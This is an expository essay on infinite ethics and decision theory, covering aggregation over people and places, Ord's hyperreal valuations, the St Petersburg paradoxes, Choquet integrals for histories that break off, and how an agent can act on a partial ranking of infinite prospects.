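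The main problem is that a change can make every person better off while lowering well-being at every place. Imagine an endless street with houses numbered by all the whole numbers, including the negative ones, where each person's well-being equals their house number. Now everyone moves to the house two numbers higher and gains 1 unit of well-being. House 10 now contains the person from house 8, whose well-being has risen to 9, so well-being in house 10 has fallen by 1. The same is true of every other house. An agent that adds up well-being outward from any house therefore concludes that the world has become worse.

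Wilkinson (2020) explains in *Infinite aggregation* that no theory can hold both that a world gets better whenever things improve for every person and that it gets better whenever things improve at every place. Wilkinson argues that theories that keep the principle about people face serious problems of their own, such as leaving worlds incomparable. Even so, it is hard to accept that the gains to the residents of the street have made the world worse.

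The result can also depend on where the agent starts counting. Suppose a line holds 1 unit of happiness per kilometre to the east of some point and 1 unit of misery per kilometre to the west. If the agent counts outward in both directions from 5 kilometres east of that point, the total settles at 10, but if it starts 5 kilometres west, the total settles at −10. So the same world is better than an empty one from one starting point and worse from the other, and our universe doesn't seem to have a natural centre to start from.

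### Ord's infinite numbers

An agent that only ranks worlds can't always multiply their values by probabilities. Ord tries to give the agent values it can multiply, using the *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers as well as ordinary ones.

Each hyperreal number can be written as an endless list of ordinary numbers. The list 5, 5, 5, … represents 5. The list 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, ω, and the list 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents the infinitesimal 1/ω. To add up an endless series, Ord lists its running totals and takes the number that this list represents. The series 1 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, so its sum is ω, and the sum of 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω.

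Suppose the infinite world in the choice between A and B contains an endless line of happy lives, worth ω in total, besides the people the agent can save. Act A is then worth

(0.99 × 10) + 0.01 × (ω + 10) = 10 + 0.01ω,

and act B is worth 1 + 0.01ω. A is better by 9, and now both acts have values of their own.

If happy and miserable lives alternate, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and it is less clear which number this list represents. Two lists represent the same number if they match at enough positions. Matching everywhere after some point is always enough. For other sets of positions, such as the odd ones, we can choose whether they are enough, provided that all our choices are consistent. The sum is 1 if the odd positions are enough and 0 if the even positions are. Nobody can write down a full set of choices, because proving that one exists requires the axiom of choice,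 which doesn't tell us how to construct it.

Ord therefore accepts only comparisons that hold for every possible set of answers. Saving ten people still beats saving one by nine, because the unclear part is the same after both acts. But with this policy, the method ranks streams of utility over time exactly as the overtaking criterion does, so it adds numbers to that ranking but no new comparisons. The method also needs a starting point in space, and Ord doesn't see how to apply it to a collection of people with no natural order.

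### What the St Petersburg game is worth

To value the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible amounts of utility in order and multiplies each by its probability.

| Amount of utility | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount × probability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The running total goes up by 1 each time the amount doubles, so it is the base-2 logarithm of the amount, rounded down. The game is therefore worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite, but smaller than ω divided by any ordinary number, even a trillion. A half chance of playing is worth exactly half as much as playing for certain, whereas in the usual arithmetic both are worth ∞.

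Suppose an endless happy life is worth ω, at 1 unit per year. On Ord's method, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth ω divided by a trillion, which is infinitely more than the St Petersburg game. Any other ordinary probability above zero also makes the chance worth more than the game. This breaks the Continuity axiom, which requires a low enough chance of the endless life, with nothing otherwise, to be worse than the game. We could give up the axiom or allow infinitely small probabilities in it, since a 1/ω chance of the endless life is worth only 1. Ord finds both options reasonable, because an endless life seems infinitely better than a game whose payoffs are all finite.

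The agent is still reckless about infinite value, because any ordinary chance of an endless life outweighs every finite good. Ord accepts this and suspects the remedy is a limit on how much morality can demand of us. On that view, pursuing a tiny chance of endless life might be better without being required. That may excuse a person who declines, but it doesn't help an agent that always takes the option it values most.

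The game's value also depends on how we arrange the sum. Adding it up toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, which is far larger than log₂ ω. The method also doesn't always rank the Petrograd game, which pays 3, 5, 9 and so on, above the St Petersburg game, even though the Petrograd game is better. If we count only payoffs up to 8, the St Petersburg game has contributed 3, but the Petrograd game has contributed only 3/2 + 5/4 = 2.75, because its payoff of 9 is not yet included. If we count payoffs up to 9, the Petrograd game leads by 3.875 to 3. The ranking therefore depends on which positions in the list count.

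Ord recognizes that the method mishandles such shifts. He suggests ordering the results from worst to best and adding over their probabilities, much as Meacham does, which would put the Petrograd game ahead by about 1. Neither version solves Lin's difficulty, since a St Petersburg ticket is still worth more than whatever it turns out to pay. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that rules this out, though he admits that doing so would be a drawback.

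### Treating the gap as ignorance

The methods so far don't apply to a history that breaks off because the agent's model stops making predictions, since such a history may have no later events to compare. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the agent treat the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues.

Suppose a model gives probability 1/4 to the next bit being 0 and 1/4 to its being 1, and leaves 1/2 unassigned. The agent values a 0 at 8 and a 1 at 4. The missing 1/2 can be split between the two outcomes in any proportion. The expected utility is (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 4) = 7 if all of it goes to 0, and (1/4 × 8) + (3/4 × 4) = 5 if all of it goes to 1. The Choquet integral, a method of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1, gives the lowest expected utility any split can produce, which is 5. The agent is sure of getting at least 4, and the model assigns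 probability 1/4 to its getting 4 more, so the integral is 4 + (1/4 × 4) = 5.

If rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst continuation of a history has no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then gives the same value as the standard theory. The standard theory gets this value by assuming that the agent has died, while the Choquet integral needs no assumption about death.

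The two approaches give different results in the "perilous" environment, where the risky action may end the interaction. Zero isn't a possible reward in this environment, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. If the agent assumes that continuation, always taking the risk beats always playing safe. If the end of the interaction is in fact death, this supposedly pessimistic rule leads the agent to take a risk it should avoid.

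The method also can't represent every attitude to a history that ends, because it always gives such a history the value of its worst continuation. An agent might consider death worse than every continuation or, if all its rewards are negative, better than the worst one. A Choquet integral of this kind can't represent either preference. Wyeth and Hutter also say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that the integral is guaranteed to be finite only if utility is bounded.

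The last point limits the method's use for infinite worlds. If the agent treats the value of an infinite world as unknown, with no lower limit, the worst case is −∞ whether the agent saves ten people or one. The two acts tie, just as they did when an infinite world of happy lives was worth +∞.

### When only a finite part is at stake

In practice, an agent may not need the more ambitious methods. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend Sum of Differences to risky options. The agent finds how much its choice changes each person's probability of having each level of well-being, multiplies each change by that level, and adds up the results. People whose prospects are the same either way contribute nothing. If the choice affects only finitely many people's prospects, the agent can reason as if those people were the only ones in the universe.

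A choice can change what happens to someone without changing what the agent can *expect* for them, and only a change in expectation counts. On some cosmological models, random fluctuations will go on producing conscious brains forever after the last stars have died. What we do today might affect which of these brains appear. But nothing in our evidence suggests that saving ten people rather than one makes any particular brain more likely, so we can ignore the brains when comparing the two options.

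The result is much like Bostrom's causal approach, but it fits better with the aim of making the world as good as possible, because the agent ranks whole worlds and ignores distant people only as a consequence of that ranking.

The reasoning no longer works if the agent might predictably affect infinitely many people. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time, and Tarsney and Wilkinson think we should give such hypotheses a probability above zero. Some of these cases are easy to judge. If an act raises the chance that infinitely many happy people will exist from 0.5 to 0.51 and does nothing else, it is better by an infinite amount.

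But a new universe would probably contain misery as well as happiness. Suppose saving the ten people also raises by p the chance that someone creates infinitely many lives worth +1 and infinitely many worth −1. The difference between A and B is now

9 + p × (1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …),

which is undefined for any p above zero. This is contamination again, except that it now affects the difference between two acts instead of their totals. The agent can't compare A and B even if p is one in a googolplex.

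Perhaps saving ten strangers has no predictable effect on whether anyone ever creates a universe, in which case there is good reason for p to be exactly zero. Tarsney and Wilkinson say that this is debatable for ordinary choices. It is much harder to believe that a choice that changes the risk of human extinction has no such effect. They conclude that for those choices, infinite effects will either dominate the comparison or make the options incomparable, and nobody yet knows which.

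Finite effects with no upper limit also cause problems. If two options both lead to futures like the one in Wilkinson's model, the difference in value between them may have no defined expectation. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that this may be the greatest challenge in the area. In 2022 they noted that nobody had combined the promising methods for such gambles with the rules for infinite worlds.

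### What is left for a zero prior

Extending the agent's values removes the dogmatist's original reason for ruling out an infinite universe, but it doesn't make every troublesome case harmless.

| Case | With extended values |
|---|---|
| Infinite universe, finite predictable effects | Harmless, because the differences have a sum |
| Altadena game or Pasadena game | Altadena is better by 1 |
| Pasadena game or nothing | Ranked only with an extra rule, such as Easwaran's |
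| Clement or Stormy | Ranked only if the agent counts by place |
| A chance of creating infinitely many good and bad lives | Often unranked |
| A history that breaks off | Ranked if the agent accepts the worst case |
| A goal stated in terms of a discarded model | Still undefined without a translation |

A dogmatist could give zero probability only to infinite effects that the extended values can't rank. This would face the same objections as ruling out infinite influence altogether. It would also make the agent's beliefs depend even more on its mathematics, because whenever someone found a way to rank another kind of infinite effect, the dogmatist would have one less reason to call that effect impossible.

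### Acting on a partial ranking

We shouldn't expect later work to fill all the gaps. Suppose a ranking of endless streams of utility prefers any stream that is better at some times and worse at none, and ranks two streams equally if they differ only in the order of utilities at finitely many times. Ord reports proofs that such a ranking either leaves some pairs unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, in which case nobody can state it in full. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) proves that under a further condition on rearranging the population, no complete ranking exists at all.

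Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, ask when we can give every stream a real-number score that ignores such swaps and satisfies a close variant of the rule that a stream is better if it is better at every time. They find that this is possible only if the utility levels available at a single time contain no set ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers. A scale of whole points from 0 to 10 meets this condition, but a scale that also includes every value in between does not. These results cover only streams that are certain to happen, so they don't address the added difficulties of risk.

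*On infinite ethics* criticizes proposals for ranking infinite prospects because they are often "silent about tons of choices". But an agent can act on a ranking with gaps. Meacham's rule permits any act unless a better one is available. Suppose the agent can choose A, which saves ten people, B, which saves one, or D, which it can't compare with either. It may choose A or D, but not B, because A is better.

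The agent can end up worse off after a series of choices. If it starts with A, it may swap A for D, since neither is better, and then swap D for B for the same reason, even though B is worse than A. It can prevent this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

When several acts remain, the agent still needs a way to choose. It could first discard every act that is worse than another, then choose among the rest by setting aside the effects it can't rank. This gives it as much guidance as a dogmatist has, without denying that the universe may be infinite. But if every act slightly changes the chance of a mixed infinite future, the first step may discard nothing. The agent then relies entirely on ignoring what it can't rank, and may knowingly disregard serious harm. Unlike the dogmatist, it can take that harm into account as soon as someone finds a way to compare it.
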